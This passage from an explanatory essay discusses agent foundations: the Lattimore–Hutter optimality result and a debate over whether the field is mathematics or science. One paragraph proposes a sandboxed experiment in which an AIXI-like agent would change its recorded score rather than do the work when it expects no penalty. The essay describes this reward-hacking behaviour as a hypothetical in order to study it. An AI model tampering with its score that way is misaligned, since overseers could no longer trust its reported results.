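Some theorems have premises that are much easier to satisfy. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, whether or not the agent resembles AIXI. The result's practical weakness is that the environment in which an agent fails has to contain a copy of that agent. Because the premises differ so much between theorems, it would be a mistake to give the whole theory a single probability of applying to real agents.

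Experiments could help with the dispute over goals. For example, researchers could give trained agents a sandboxed task where changing the recorded score is easier than doing the work and the agents have good evidence that nobody will penalise the change. An agent like AIXI would change the score, while one that treats the score as evidence of what someone wants would have a reason not to.

### Is agent foundations mathematics or science?

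*Agent foundations* is the mostly mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. Some researchers want the theory of AIXI to be the field's central framework, a view expressed in *AIXI Agent foundations*. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) argues that the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Its subject is a real phenomenon, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical, and Altair finds it hard to think of an experiment that would help at this stage. Altair compares it to the theory of computation, which researchers developed without experiments and before modern computers existed.

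In a long reply to Altair's post, a critic objects that elegant mathematics usually doesn't describe anything practical, and that people remember the exceptions. Computation may be unusual in how neatly it can be formalised. The critic adds that researchers can already test their theories on humans and current AI models. If a theory of agency gives no insight into either, there is little reason to trust it about more powerful agents.

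Altair answers that the work is at an earlier stage. Altair constantly considers whether the assumptions match reality when formulating conjectures, and intends to apply the theory once it contains strong claims. This is a reasonable defence of doing mathematics first, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe the assumptions in the meantime.

The comparison with computation is also weaker than it looks. Commenters noted that Alan Turing developed his theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics, whereas Altair had suggested that he wanted to build better computers. More importantly, mathematicians became confident in the definition of computation partly because Turing machines, the λ-calculus and other independent definitions turned out to describe the same functions. Definitions of a good agent have not converged in this way, since Bayes optimality, asymptotic optimality and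 Pareto optimality describe different sets of agents.

Another commenter compared the field to string theory, which physicists criticise for making no testable predictions, and asked for a prediction about existing systems. A third said they had predicted that language models, without further training, would do reasonably well at predicting the output of random programs, and that this had apparently turned out to be true, but called the link to Solomonoff induction very loose. Success at this task is some evidence that the theory of universal prediction describes real models, but not that they seek reward as AIXI does.
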